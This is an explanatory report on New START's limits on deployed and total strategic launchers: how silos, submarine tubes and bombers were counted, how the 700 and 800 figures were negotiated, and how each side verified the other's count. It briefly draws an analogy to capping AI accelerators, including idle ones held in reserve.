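# New START's limit of 800 deployed and nondeployed strategic launchers, and its use as a model for capping AI accelerators

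## The treaty, its three limits and the weapons they covered

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, was in force from 5 February 2011 to 5 February 2026. By the end, it was the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals. One of its three numerical limits applied to warheads, and the other two were overlapping limits on the equipment that delivers them. Each country could have no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and no more than 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not. An empty missile silo, which could be loaded later, counted toward the 800 but not the 700.

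### Warheads, missiles and launchers

New START limited "strategic offensive arms", a term that neither it nor its 1991 predecessor defined. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the US government's commentary for the Senate, explains that "strategic" generally indicates intercontinental range and that "offensive" distinguishes these weapons from missile defences.

The treaty covered three kinds of weapon. Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) fly from launchers on land, and submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) fly from tubes in a submarine's hull. Heavy bombers are long-range aircraft, and the treaty limited those that could carry nuclear bombs or nuclear-armed missiles. The American bombers that still have a nuclear role are the B-52H and the B-2; the treaty listed the Tu-95MS and the Tu-160 for Russia.

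The treaty distinguished between a ballistic missile, its warhead and its launcher, which people often confuse. The warhead is the nuclear explosive. It travels inside a reentry vehicle, which the Congressional Research Service, in *The New START Treaty* (2022), describes as a cone-shaped container that protects the warhead from heat and stress as it reenters the atmosphere. The missile is the rocket, which may carry one or more warheads. The launcher holds the missile and fires it. Each silo, mobile launcher (a heavy vehicle that carries and raises a single missile) or submarine launch tube is one strategic launcher. A crew can remove a missile from its launcher and later reload the launcher with the same missile or another.

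The United States keeps its Minuteman III ICBMs in underground silos at bases in Wyoming, Montana and North Dakota. Each loaded silo holds one missile with one warhead. The missile originally carried three warheads, and the United States reduced that to one to comply with New START, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). Under the treaty, the Air Force cut its deployed missiles from 450 to 400 but kept all 450 silos. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* calls the 50 spare silos "warm", meaning that they could take missiles again, though it says reloading them would probably take several years.

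An American Ohio-class submarine has 20 missile tubes in use (it had 24 before New START), so it counted as 20 launchers under the treaty. The fleet of 14 submarines counted as 280. Not all of these launchers hold missiles at once, because submarines spend long periods in overhaul. The Congressional Research Service assumes that two are in overhaul, which leaves at most 240 tubes loaded. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, reports that each Trident missile can carry up to eight warheads but usually has four or five, for an average of about 90 warheads per submarine.

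Bombers have no separate launcher. The aircraft itself was the unit, and each one counted as one.

### What each limit counted

Article II of the *New START Treaty* set these limits for each country:

- 700 deployed ICBMs, deployed SLBMs and deployed heavy bombers (the deployed limit);
- 1,550 warheads on those deployed missiles and bombers;
- 800 deployed and nondeployed ICBM launchers, SLBM launchers and heavy bombers (the total limit).

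Under the treaty, a deployed launcher contained a missile and was not used for testing, training or space launches. All other launchers were nondeployed, except for a minor class of test and training launchers that were not counted.

The deployed limit counted missiles in deployed launchers, while the total limit counted the launchers themselves, whether or not they held missiles. A missile in storage therefore counted toward neither, although the two governments had to keep such missiles at declared sites and tell each other where they were. Removing a one-warhead missile from its silo for maintenance lowered the deployed and warhead counts by one each but left the total unchanged. Unloading 20 missiles with 90 warheads from a submarine lowered the deployed count by 20 and the warhead count by 90, but the submarine's 20 tubes still counted toward the 800.

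The warhead limit counted the reentry vehicles mounted on each missile. Each bomber counted as one warhead, though an American bomber could carry up to 20 bombs or cruise missiles. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains that neither country keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers day to day, so counting the weapons on board would have given zero. It adds that bombers are too slow for a first strike, so the United States considered it harmless to undercount their weapons. In September 2022 the United States had 43 deployed bombers, which counted as 43 warheads but could have carried as many as 860 weapons.

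The American figures for 1 September 2022, which the Congressional Research Service takes from the State Department, show how the three counts fitted together.

| US weapon | Launchers and bombers, deployed or not (limit 800) | Deployed missiles and bombers (limit 700) | Warheads counted (limit 1,550) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III ICBM | 454 | 396 | 396 |
| Trident SLBM | 280 | 220 | 981 |
| B-52 bomber | 46 | 33 | 33 |
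| B-2 bomber | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 800 | 659 | 1,420 |

(The total limit covered test launchers too, so the Minuteman row runs slightly above the 450 silos at the operational bases.)

The United States was exactly at the total limit on that date, so it could not have added a launcher or a nuclear bomber without removing another from the count. It was 41 below the deployed limit and 130 below the warhead limit, so it could have loaded more missiles into launchers it already had. Of the 800 launchers and bombers, 659 were deployed. The rest were 58 ICBM launchers, 60 submarine tubes and 23 bombers.

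The U.S. Department of State says only that the limits of 700, 1,550 and 800 were based on analysis by Defense Department planners for the 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of American nuclear policy.

### Seven years, and a free choice of mix

Article II gave each country seven years from the treaty's entry into force, until 5 February 2018, to meet the limits.

The same article also gave each country the right to decide the "composition and structure" of its own arsenal within the limits. Since a silo, a submarine tube and a bomber each counted as one toward the total, a government could replace any of them with any other. The United States put most of its warheads on submarine missiles, which carried 981 of the 1,420, or about 69 per cent, in the 2022 figures.

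The earlier START I treaty, of 1991, allowed each side 1,600 delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads, with lower limits within the warhead total for those on heavy ICBMs and on mobile ICBMs. The U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty* text counts each deployed missile and its launcher together as one unit. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads, but it did not limit missiles, bombers or launchers, and it let each government define "deployed" for itself. New START restored shared definitions and a limit on delivery equipment, but not START I's limits on particular types of weapon. The Congressional Research Service attributes their absence partly to declining concern with Cold War theories of stability and partly to an American wish to keep flexibility over its own forces.

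### From signature to expiry

Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev set the goals for the treaty in London in April 2009. In Moscow that July, they agreed on ranges for two limits, 500 to 1,100 delivery vehicles and 1,500 to 1,675 warheads. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the two sides agreed later in the negotiations to pursue a limit on the total number of deployed and nondeployed launchers. Its purpose was to constrain break-out, a rapid rise above a treaty's limits using equipment already held.

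The two presidents signed the treaty in Prague on 8 April 2010. The US Senate approved it on 22 December by 71 votes to 26, and both houses of the Russian parliament followed in January. The treaty entered into force on 5 February 2011, when the two foreign ministers exchanged the ratification documents in Munich. Both governments announced that they had met the limits by the deadline in February 2018.

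The treaty had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. The Trump administration tried and failed to negotiate a shorter extension in the second half of 2020. President Joe Biden then offered the full five years, Russia accepted, and the two countries completed the extension on 3 February 2021, two days before the treaty would have lapsed.

On 21 February 2023 Russia announced that it was suspending implementation of New START. The treaty required each country to hand over a complete set of data every six months and notify the other of changes in between, and it allowed each 18 short-notice inspections a year. Russia stopped the notifications and suspended inspections during the war in Ukraine, according to CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires*. New START formally stayed in force because Russia had not withdrawn, which was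 a separate procedure requiring three months' notice.

In September 2025 Russia proposed that both countries keep to the central limits for one year after the treaty ended. The United States did not respond, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026), and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Nothing has replaced it. The American, Russian and Chinese presidents announced a dialogue on nuclear risks when they met in November 2026, but their statement laid out no steps toward limits on arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

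### Chips held in reserve

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, and the best-known kind is the data-centre GPU, or graphics processing unit. Developers train the most capable models on many thousands of accelerators working together, so some people who want to bound the pace or risks of AI development propose a compute cap, which would limit how much computing capacity a state or company may hold or use. A cap on holdings appeals to them because a chip is a physical object that somebody can in principle count, while a finished model is a file that anyone with access can copy. Some accelerators, however, sit in warehouses or in racks that have no power yet. If a cap covers only running chips, an owner can stay under it and still build up a stock to switch on later, much as a government could have kept any number of empty silos if only loaded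 ones were limited. A cap on every chip also counts spares and units awaiting installation, which contribute no computing until someone puts them to use.

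## Why a limit on all launchers was added to the limit on deployed ones

START I, the 1991 treaty that New START replaced, counted nearly all empty launchers as loaded, so it had little need for a separate limit on them. Under the treaty, most ICBM launchers and every submarine tube were always "considered to contain" a missile. A silo therefore counted toward START I's limit of 1,600 delivery vehicles until its owner eliminated it, even when it was empty.

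An empty launcher was also still counted as carrying warheads. Each type of missile had an agreed number of warheads, and the Congressional Research Service's *Strategic Arms Control After START* explains that a launcher continued to count with that number even after its owner had deactivated it or converted it to another use. The two governments chose this method because each could find and count the other's large delivery vehicles (its missiles and bombers) but could not monitor how many warheads a missile really carried.

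By the treaty's last years the counts had drifted well away from the real forces. The US State Department's *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* (2010), a fact sheet from August of that year, lists the anomalies. The United States had retired the Peacekeeper, a ten-warhead ICBM, and its empty silos still counted as deployed launchers. It had also converted four Trident submarines to carry cruise missiles. Their 96 tubes could no longer hold a ballistic missile, and all 96 still counted as deployed. So did launchers awaiting elimination, many of which could not have fired anything. Oddest of all, some submarine missiles in a storage bunker counted as deployed while others next to them did not, depending on how many tubes the submarine fleet had. (Every tube had to have a missile on paper, so stored missiles presumably made up the number.)

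Russia's count was inflated as well. Under START rules, it had 811 launchers with 3,906 warheads in July 2009. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2009), an independent research website, put the actual numbers at 631 and 2,822, so by its count more than a fifth of the official launchers were not in the actual force. For the United States, *New START* (Pifer, 2010) compares an official count of more than 5,900 warheads with about 2,200 in service, though much of that difference arose because the rules counted more warheads on each missile than it carried.

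Such errors matter more as limits fall. The 96 useless tubes took up 6 per cent of an allowance of 1,600, and they would have taken up nearly 14 per cent of an allowance of 700. Still, the old rule had one advantage. A government gained nothing by leaving a launcher empty, because it had to destroy the launcher to stop it counting toward the limit.

### What changed when empty launchers counted as empty

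The US State Department argued that New START's definition of a deployed launcher as one that holds a missile was closer to the ordinary meaning of "deployed" and gave a truer picture of each side's forces. The definition also meant that a launcher left the deployed count as soon as a crew removed its missile, without anyone having to fill in a silo or cut up a submarine.

If the treaty had limited only deployed missiles and bombers, to 700, and warheads, to 1,550, a government with too many missiles could have met both limits by removing some from their launchers. It could then have kept every empty silo and tube in working order and built more, since empty launchers would not have counted toward either limit.

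The American fact sheet presents the new definition as an improvement on START, but it was the Russian delegation that pressed for it in late 2009. US Mission Geneva's *START Follow-on Negotiations, Geneva* (2009), a leaked diplomatic cable, records a meeting on 10 November at which the Americans still defended a version of the old rule. Their draft treated a new submarine's tubes as deployed from the day the submarine entered the water, before it carried any missiles. Their representative, Dr Warner of the Defense Department, also suggested that a missile removed for only 72 to 96 hours and kept at its base should still count as deployed, which would save both sides a good deal of paperwork. Colonel Ilin, the deputy head of the Russian delegation, refused. He said that once a missile was out of its launcher, both were nondeployed, however short the interval. A colleague added that the extra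 notifications were no problem, because they would show the real state of each base.

Later in the same meeting, the delegations found a gap in this definition. Warner proposed that the tubes of a submarine spending months or years in a shipyard should not count toward the ceiling on delivery vehicles. Ilin was willing to draft language for that. Another Russian delegate, Koshelev, asked how the treaty would record this larger number of launchers, and said the idea sounded more like de-alerting (taking weapons off ready status) than reductions. Ilin noted that Russia had already proposed a limit on deployed and nondeployed launchers together, partly to restrain launchers awaiting elimination or conversion. Warner replied that he had not meant to reopen discussion of a "third limit", the negotiators' name for what became the total limit of 800.

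The Russian position was consistent, because a strict definition of "deployed" excludes all empty launchers from the deployed limit, while a total limit still counts them.

### The break-out argument

The official American rationale takes up only a couple of sentences. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the total limit restrains break-out by constraining the nondeployed launchers and bombers available for deployment. Each government therefore has to stay within 800 when it decides whether to store new systems and whether to keep old ones. The Federation of American Scientists gave the same purpose in 2026, after the treaty had expired. Neither account spells out the whole argument, which needs at least these premises:

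1. The limits of 700 and 1,550 apply only to deployed weapons.
2. A government can take a missile out of the deployed count by unloading it, and can put it back by loading it again.
3. Each side has spare missiles and warheads, and the treaty sets no limit on how many.
4. A missile needs a launcher, and a government can load an existing launcher sooner than it can build a new one.
5. Each side can count the other's launchers well enough to notice a violation.

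If all five hold, a government that decided to ignore the deployed limit could quickly field only as many missiles as it had launchers to put them in. A limit on all launchers, including empty ones, therefore caps how far the government could quickly exceed the deployed limit.

The first two premises follow from the treaty's definitions. The Russian delegation made the third explicit when it pointed out that a crew could mount stored warheads on stored missiles and place the assembled weapons in empty launchers (Semenov 2021, *Strategic Offensive Arms Control in Russia-U.S. Relations*). Anatoly Antonov, the chief Russian negotiator, liked to say that "warheads do not fly on their own". START I had relied for fifteen years on each side's ability to count launchers.

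The two delegations disagreed about how quickly the United States could add weapons. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, said several times that it would be a lengthy process and that Russia would see the signs through its national technical means, chiefly satellites. The slow reloading of the "warm" Minuteman silos supports her point. But a country could still break out of the limits slowly, and warning helps the other side only if it can respond in time. The American objection therefore weakens the case for a very tight limit on empty launchers more than the case for having a limit at all.

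The argument also covers only increases in the number of missiles and bombers. A crew can add warheads to a missile already in its launcher without changing any launcher count.

### The arithmetic of the two limits

Let D be the number of deployed missiles and bombers a country has, and N its number of nondeployed launchers and bombers. Then:

- D ≤ 700
- D + N ≤ 800

D and N can be added even though one limit counts missiles and the other counts launchers, because under New START every deployed missile sat in exactly one deployed launcher and each bomber counted as one unit under both limits. The US State Department notes that this was not always true of missiles under START.

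Under the limit of 800, a country with D deployed launchers can have up to 800 − D nondeployed ones. The fewer it deploys, the more it can keep in reserve. People sometimes describe the treaty as allowing a reserve of 100, which is right only for a country with the full 700 deployed.

| Deployed missiles and bombers | Idle launchers and bombers allowed | Idle items it could deploy within the 700 limit | Idle items it could deploy only by breaking the 700 limit |
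|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 659 (the United States in September 2022) | 141 | 41 | 100 |
| 527 | 273 | 173 | 100 |

A country with 527 deployed launchers and bombers could hold another 273 that are not deployed. Putting all of them into service would raise its deployed force by about 52 per cent, and the first 173 additions would be legal. The two limits therefore do little to hold a country near its current level if that level is low. They do cap how far it can exceed the deployed limit of 700. Whatever its starting point, a country that deploys every launcher and bomber it may own reaches 800, which is 100, or one-seventh, above that limit.

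In practice, the excess would have been smaller. Test launchers took up part of the 800, and a submarine could not take missiles during an overhaul. A country could also own fewer than 800 launchers, and one with 650 in total could not have exceeded the deployed limit without building more.

The size of the excess depends entirely on the gap between the two limits. If the total limit had also been 700, a country could not have exceeded the deployed limit with the launchers it was allowed to own. But then every silo under repair and every submarine in the shipyard would have reduced the number of missiles it could deploy, because it would have had no spare launchers. Both sides therefore benefited from some gap and had to negotiate its size.

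### How the negotiators reached 700 and 800

Semenov wrote the main account of the bargaining for the PIR Center, a Moscow research institute. He draws on leaked American cables and Gottemoeller's memoir, *Negotiating the New START Treaty* (2021). The cables are American notes, so they give the Russian positions secondhand.

Russia came to the talks unhappy with the Moscow Treaty, which limited only warheads. The United States could comply by taking warheads off its missiles and storing them, which according to Semenov created a large break-out potential. In 2009 the United States opened with a similar proposal, a central limit on "operationally deployed" warheads. This would end START's over-counting and show each side what the other had in service. The Russian delegation was more concerned about the warheads the United States could put back on its missiles.

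The wide ranges in the Joint Understanding, which the two presidents signed in July 2009, reflected the disagreement. The United States wanted 1,500 warheads and up to 1,100 delivery vehicles, while Russia wanted 1,675 warheads and 500 delivery vehicles. The American numbers would have left a lot of room on US missiles for extra warheads, and the Russian numbers would have removed most of it.

Official American accounts of the later agreement on a total limit leave out who asked for it. Semenov credits Russia and calls the limit one of its delegation's major accomplishments. He cites a cable on a session of 1 June 2009, before the Joint Understanding, at which the Russians already insisted on three limits. The American record of the November meeting also describes the total limit as Russia's proposal, so the claim does not rest only on Semenov, who works at a Moscow institute and might be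 expected to credit his own side. According to Semenov, the United States at first opposed the idea because the Joint Understanding had not provided for it and because the Americans thought their own limit on delivery vehicles was enough.

Empty silos were not Russia's main worry. The 14 Trident submarines still had 24 tubes each, or 336 in all, which makes 2,688 warheads at full load. Russian military experts themselves put the figure at over 2,000, well above the eventual limit of 1,550. Members of the State Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament, had noticed that two of these submarines would usually be in port for overhaul. The negotiators warned that the Duma might balk at ratifying a treaty that ignored them. (Two submarines have 48 tubes, enough for 384 warheads.)

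The Americans offered other reassurances instead. They were willing to declare and limit the warheads stored at their bomber bases, and to work out inspections of spare warheads. *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces*, summarising cables that two Swiss newspapers obtained, also reports an offer of perimeter monitoring at two warhead storage sites. The Americans also countered by proposing a limit on nondeployed mobile ICBMs, which only Russia had. This conflicted with a long-standing Russian view that no type of strategic weapon should be treated more strictly than another.

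The reported numbers moved as follows.

| Stage | Deployed missiles and bombers | All launchers and bombers |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Understanding, July 2009 | United States 1,100; Russia 500 | No limit |
| Talks in autumn 2009 | United States 800; Russia 500 or 550 | United States 850; Russia 600 |
| Treaty, April 2010 | 700 | 800 |

The sources differ on Russia's autumn figure for deployed weapons. The website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces gives 500, while the cable from US Mission Geneva records a Russian proposal of 550 on 9 November. The website also reports that the two presidents apparently had to intervene to settle on 700.

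Antonov told Gottemoeller privately that accepting a total limit of even 700 launchers would be a serious concession, but Russia eventually accepted 800. The two sides reached the final numbers through package deals that traded several issues at once. The presidents' national security advisers exchanged some of these offers, and the two countries' most senior military officers discussed others. The Americans held out for high limits partly because they had not finished the Nuclear Posture Review and so had not settled the future of their forces. They had also agreed that missiles with conventional warheads would count like any others, and they wanted room to deploy some.

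### Where the figure of 800 came from

The aim of preventing break-out explains why the treaty limited total launchers, but not why it set the limit at 800. Russia's proposed limit of 600 would have allowed a smaller break-out, and so would a limit of 750.

Maintenance and overhaul partly explain why the total limit was higher than the deployed limit. The US State Department wrote in a fact sheet that the limits gave the United States considerable flexibility in light of its normal operational practices, and that it expected to have up to two Trident submarines in long overhauls at any time. Their 48 tubes account for just under half of the gap of 100 between the limits. Silos under repair, bombers at repair plants and test launchers could have filled the rest, but the fact sheet gives no total for them. The Russian figures of 550 and 600 also suggest that overhaul is not the full explanation,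 because a gap of 50 would have been enough for the 48 tubes.

Pifer, a former American diplomat, offers a broader version of this explanation. He wrote in April 2010 that the limits "accommodate the planned U.S. force structure". He expected the United States to keep 400 to 450 Minuteman missiles, up to 336 submarine missiles and a small number of B-52 bombers. The missiles alone come to between 736 and 786, so the planned force fits closely under a total of 800, with room for 14 to 64 bombers. A limit of 600 would have forced deep cuts. Pifer took Russia's proposal of 500 as a sign that it planned to have a smaller force. He wrote before the treaty text was public, relying on official briefings and conversations with American officials. His article is good evidence that 800 suited Washington, but weaker evidence of how the negotiators arrived at it.

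The record best supports a compromise between opposing numbers. The total of 800 lies between Russia's proposed 600 and the American 850, and the deployed limit of 700 lies between Russia's 500 or 550 and the American 800. Both limits ended up closer to the American numbers. Most likely, Russia won the principle of a total limit, and the United States largely got the level it wanted, which spared most of its planned force.

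The State Department's statement that all three limits rested on analysis by Defense Department planners is compatible with this. The American delegation could learn from such analysis how low it could safely go, but not what Russia would accept. None of these documents, from the official commentaries to the cables and Semenov's history, contains a calculation that produces 800 or shows why the gap should be 100.

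## When a silo, a submarine tube or a bomber counted as nondeployed

Almost every launcher and bomber under New START was either deployed or nondeployed at any given time, and a government close to the deployed limit had to know which. The rules are in Articles III and IV of the treaty and in its Protocol, a longer document that holds the definitions and procedures. The status of a silo or a submarine tube depended on whether it held a missile, and the status of a bomber depended on its location. Test and training launchers were nondeployed because of their purpose, even with a missile inside.

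A launcher counted as nondeployed unless it held a missile, whereas a bomber counted as deployed unless it was at a repair plant, at a factory or in the test fleet. Most of the odd results come from this difference in defaults.

### Silos and mobile launchers

When a crew lifted a missile out of a silo, both the silo and the missile became nondeployed. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* applies this to removal "for any reason" and gives maintenance as an example. Reloading the silo made both deployed.

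The treaty adopted Colonel Ilin's strict rule that every removal counted, without the exception Dr Warner had wanted for brief ones. The rule had little effect on the totals, since a silo under maintenance changes the deployed count by one, but it had more effect on what each side learned about the other. The US State Department expected the constant notices of removals and installations to give a much clearer view of how the other country operated and maintained its missiles.

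A silo or submarine tube counted as deployed if it held a missile, even one without a warhead. If a crew took the warhead off a Minuteman but left the missile in its silo, the warhead count fell by one and the deployed count did not change. American missiles are stored and transported in stages, and the treaty counted the first stage of such a missile as the missile. A silo that held only a first stage therefore presumably did not count as empty.

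Some Russian missiles travel inside launch canisters, and for these the treaty kept a little of START's old habit of presuming that a launcher was full. It considered a canister to contain a missile from the time it left the plant where workers had installed one until somebody fired the missile or removed it for elimination. Russia could not have called a mobile launcher empty by claiming that the canister on its back was. (Canisters with training models inside and canisters on static display were exceptions.)

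Mobile launchers, unlike silos, can move, so they also needed rules about location. A launcher with a missile aboard had to have a home at an ICBM base, where a maintenance facility could support it, but it could go anywhere in the field. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* accepts this because missiles dispersed in the field are hard to destroy, which is stabilising because their owner has less reason to fire early in a crisis. An empty launcher was more restricted: it could be anywhere inside an ICBM base, or travel between declared facilities on trips of no more than 30 days each.

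The American commentary does not explain why the treaty restricts the empty vehicle more than the armed one, but the risk of break-out may be the reason. An empty launcher has no missile to protect by moving around, and one that dropped out of sight could become part of a hidden reserve.

### One submarine through an overhaul

Suppose an Ohio-class submarine with a missile in each of its 20 tubes is due for a refuelling overhaul.

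1. In port, crews lift the missiles out one at a time. Each tube has its own status, so halfway through the job the submarine has ten deployed launchers and ten nondeployed ones.
2. The missiles go into storage at a declared facility, and the United States tells Russia about the change.
3. The empty submarine goes to the shipyard. All 20 tubes are nondeployed, and all 20 still count toward the 800 for as long as the overhaul lasts.
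4. When the submarine returns to service, crews load it again, with the same missiles or others, and each tube becomes deployed as its missile goes in.

The treaty did not restrict where nondeployed submarine tubes could be. A restriction was hardly necessary, since a tube cannot leave its submarine and counted toward the total wherever the submarine went. The treaty allowed deployed tubes only on ballistic missile submarines, which ruled out putting them on surface ships.

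At step 4, a country already at the limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers could not load 20 more until it had taken 20 others out of service. The simplest way was to empty the next submarine due for overhaul before loading the one that had just come back. Up to two Trident submarines were in long overhauls at any time, so this was routine scheduling. By September 2022 the United States was far enough below the deployed limit to load two whole submarines without unloading anything else.

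The United States had 60 empty tubes on that date, the number on three submarines. The published totals do not show which submarines had the empty tubes, and some may have been on submarines that still carried missiles in their other tubes.

### Why bombers needed a test of location

Counting a bomber as deployed only when it carried weapons would not have worked, because neither country kept its bombers loaded day to day. Nearly every bomber would have counted as nondeployed, even though crews could have armed it with weapons stored on or near its base.

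The treaty therefore treated a bomber as out of service when it was at certain plants. A bomber equipped for nuclear weapons was deployed unless it was at a repair facility or a production facility, or belonged to the test fleet. Nondeployed bombers could be at repair facilities, production facilities and flight test centres, and the definition of an air base excluded all three, so the categories did not overlap. Routine servicing at the home base presumably left a bomber deployed even if it could not fly that day, whereas a silo that was empty for a day was nondeployed.

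A temporary visit to another site did not change a weapon's status either. The treaty used "based" for the facility that supported a weapon's long-term operations and "located" for where the weapon was at a given time. A B-52 that flew to another airfield for a week kept its home base in the shared database and remained deployed. It could also spend time abroad if the United States notified Russia, although neither country could permanently base its strategic weapons outside its own territory.

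Article IV restricted where nondeployed bombers could be kept, which prevented a government from parking surplus bombers at a spare airfield, calling them a reserve and freeing places under the deployed limit. Test bombers could be based only at flight test centres, and other nondeployed bombers could be only at repair or production facilities. Article IV also limited each country to ten test bombers because, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis*, inspectors had no right to inspect them. Without the cap, a government could have moved any number of working bombers into a class that the other side could not check. Those bombers would have escaped the deployed limit, though they would still have counted toward the 800.

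The American figures for September 2022 listed 23 nondeployed bombers, including ten B-2s. If the United States was following these rules, at most ten of the 23 were test aircraft, so at least 13 were at repair or production facilities.

### Launchers for tests and training

New START kept one exception from the earlier treaty. Test launchers, training silos and launchers at space launch facilities were nondeployed "whether or not they contain" a missile, according to the US State Department. A test launcher containing a missile counted toward the limit of 800 but not toward the deployed or warhead counts. Without this exception, a country at the limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers would have had to withdraw one from service whenever it prepared a test flight.

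A test based on purpose is weak because a silo looks much the same whatever its owner intends to do with it. A government could have relabelled a working silo as a training silo, left the missile inside and lowered its deployed count. To prevent this, the treaty limited where test and training launchers could be and how many there could be. Test launchers were allowed only at test ranges, and training launchers only at test ranges, training facilities and ICBM bases.

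Relabelling a silo as a training silo would have been easiest at an ICBM base, where a training silo could sit among operational ones. The treaty therefore allowed a base for silo missiles only one training silo for each type of missile assigned to it. That kept the possible gain very small, though the two governments later argued over the training label.

### Launchers and bombers that did not fit the pattern

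Some items fell outside the ordinary rules or produced results that the word "deployed" would not suggest.

A soft-site launcher was any fixed launcher on land other than a silo, such as an open launch pad. The US State Department lists these as the only kind of ballistic missile launcher that the limit of 800 did not cover. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* is a little narrower and says that they were neither deployed nor nondeployed "when used for testing, training, or space launch". That wording does not settle whether a soft-site launcher holding an operational missile would have counted. A government would have had no obvious lawful place for one, though, because Article IV allowed deployed ICBM launchers only at ICBM bases, which the treaty defined by their silos or mobile launchers. Neither document explains why the negotiators exempted the test pads. A launcher in the open at a known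 site is easy to watch and destroy, so it would have been a poor way to hide a reserve.

Nuclear bombers sent to Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona for conversion or to await elimination still counted as deployed, even if they would never carry a weapon again. The treaty counted every bomber as deployed unless it was a test aircraft or was at a repair or production facility, and Davis-Monthan was not treated as either kind of facility. For record-keeping, the Fourth Agreed Statement in Part Nine of the Protocol treated each of these bombers as based at a declared air base and only located at Davis-Monthan.

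The State Department had criticised START for counting launchers as deployed while they awaited elimination. New START ended that practice for silos and submarine tubes but kept it for these bombers. Each bomber counted against all three limits until the work on it was finished, which gave the United States some reason to finish it.

A silo under construction did not count until builders had installed its door and closed it. It then counted toward the 800 as an empty launcher.

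The table sets these cases beside the ordinary ones.

| Item | What decided its status | Counted toward the 700 | Counted toward the 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silo holding a missile | Content | Yes (the missile) | Yes |
| Silo empty for one day's maintenance | Content | No | Yes |
| Tube on a submarine in overhaul | Content | No | Yes |
| Bomber visiting another airfield | Location | Yes | Yes |
| Bomber at a repair facility | Location | No | Yes |
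| Bomber awaiting elimination at Davis-Monthan | Location, under a special provision | Yes | Yes |
| Test bomber | Purpose | No | Yes |
| Test silo holding a missile | Purpose | No | Yes |
| Test launcher on an open pad | Exempt as a soft-site launcher | No | No |
| Silo without a door | Not yet subject to the treaty | No | No |

### When a new launcher or bomber began to count

Article III fixed a starting point for each kind of equipment:

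- a silo, when its door was first in place and closed;
- a mobile launcher, when it first left the factory;
- a submarine tube, when its submarine first entered the water;
- a bomber, when its airframe first came out of the building where workers had assembled it.

A satellite has some chance of seeing each of these events, which is probably why the negotiators chose them. Launch tubes are much harder to count in a half-built submarine inside a construction hall than in a submarine afloat.

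New equipment normally entered the total as nondeployed, because a new silo or submarine had no missiles in it yet and a new bomber was still at its production facility. The negotiators had dropped the American draft rule that would have counted a new submarine's tubes as deployed before it carried any missiles.

A country with 800 launchers and bombers therefore had to remove 20 from the count before it launched a submarine with 20 tubes, even if the submarine would not carry missiles for another year. The limit did not apply to construction work, so a government could prepare several silos up to the point of fitting their doors without using any of its allowance. Such silos were a possible source of break-out beyond the 800, though a slower one than finished silos, and the digging would have been visible from above.

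Missiles also became subject to the treaty when they first left the factory, although a stored missile counted toward none of the limits. The owner had to give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled missile left the factory. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* says that such notices helped each side follow missile movements by satellite. The treaty did not limit spare missiles, but each government could at least track how many the other was making, which helped guard against break-out.

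### How each side checked the other's count

These counts were based on a shared database. The two governments had to exchange a first full set of data within 45 days of the treaty's entry into force, by 22 March 2011, and they updated it every six months. Between updates, each notified the other of changes, usually through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, the offices they use for such messages.

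A government had five days to report that a launcher had become deployed or nondeployed, longer than the 72 to 96 hours that Warner had wanted to ignore. If a crew removed a missile on Monday and replaced it on Thursday, the first notice wasn't due until Saturday, so the database could briefly show a silo as full when it was empty. The government still had to report both changes.

The deadline for each notice ran from the change itself, so the other side learned of loading only after it had happened. A government could load several empty silos before the other side received the first notice. But if reloading took years, as the Federation of American Scientists expects for the spare Minuteman silos, the government could not load them all unannounced. The other side would either receive notices throughout or see missiles being moved in satellite images without receiving any.

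Article VIII provided a weaker form of advance warning. It required a government to take steps to reassure the other side only if that government itself thought its actions might look ambiguous. These steps could include giving advance notice of activity connected with deployment or higher readiness. If the government saw no ambiguity, the other side could raise its concern in the treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission.

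Every missile also had a unique identifier, which the database used to track its location. If a crew moved missile 1207 from silo A to the base's maintenance facility, the database should soon show silo A as nondeployed and the missile as being at that facility. If Russian inspectors then found missile 1207 in silo B, which the United States had declared empty, they would know that the entries for both the silo and the missile were false. Without identifiers, a country could more easily have blamed the discrepancy on a clerical error about the silo.

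Satellites could not show whether a closed silo was empty. The treaty banned concealment that impeded monitoring, but it allowed existing kinds of cover at ICBM bases and shelters that protect weapons from the weather, because banning them would have disrupted normal operations. The parties therefore relied mainly on inspectors to confirm that a launcher was empty.

New START had two types of inspection. Type One inspections took place at bases for ICBMs, missile submarines and nuclear bombers. Inspectors could check the declared number and types of deployed and nondeployed weapons there, and confirm that there were no undeclared ones. For a silo listed as nondeployed, this meant confirming that it held no missile. Type Two inspections covered nondeployed weapons at other declared facilities, as well as conversions, eliminations and sites that had once held strategic weapons. The Congressional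 Research Service describes the monitoring system as less costly and complex than START's. Part of the saving came from merging inspections, since a single Type One visit did work that had required two kinds of visit under START.

Inspectors could also check what their hosts told them in the briefing before an inspection. The treaty's definition of "declared data" included these briefings along with the database and the notices. This helped with the five-day delay because, if a crew had emptied a silo the day before, the hosts could say so in the briefing and the inspectors had the right to confirm it.

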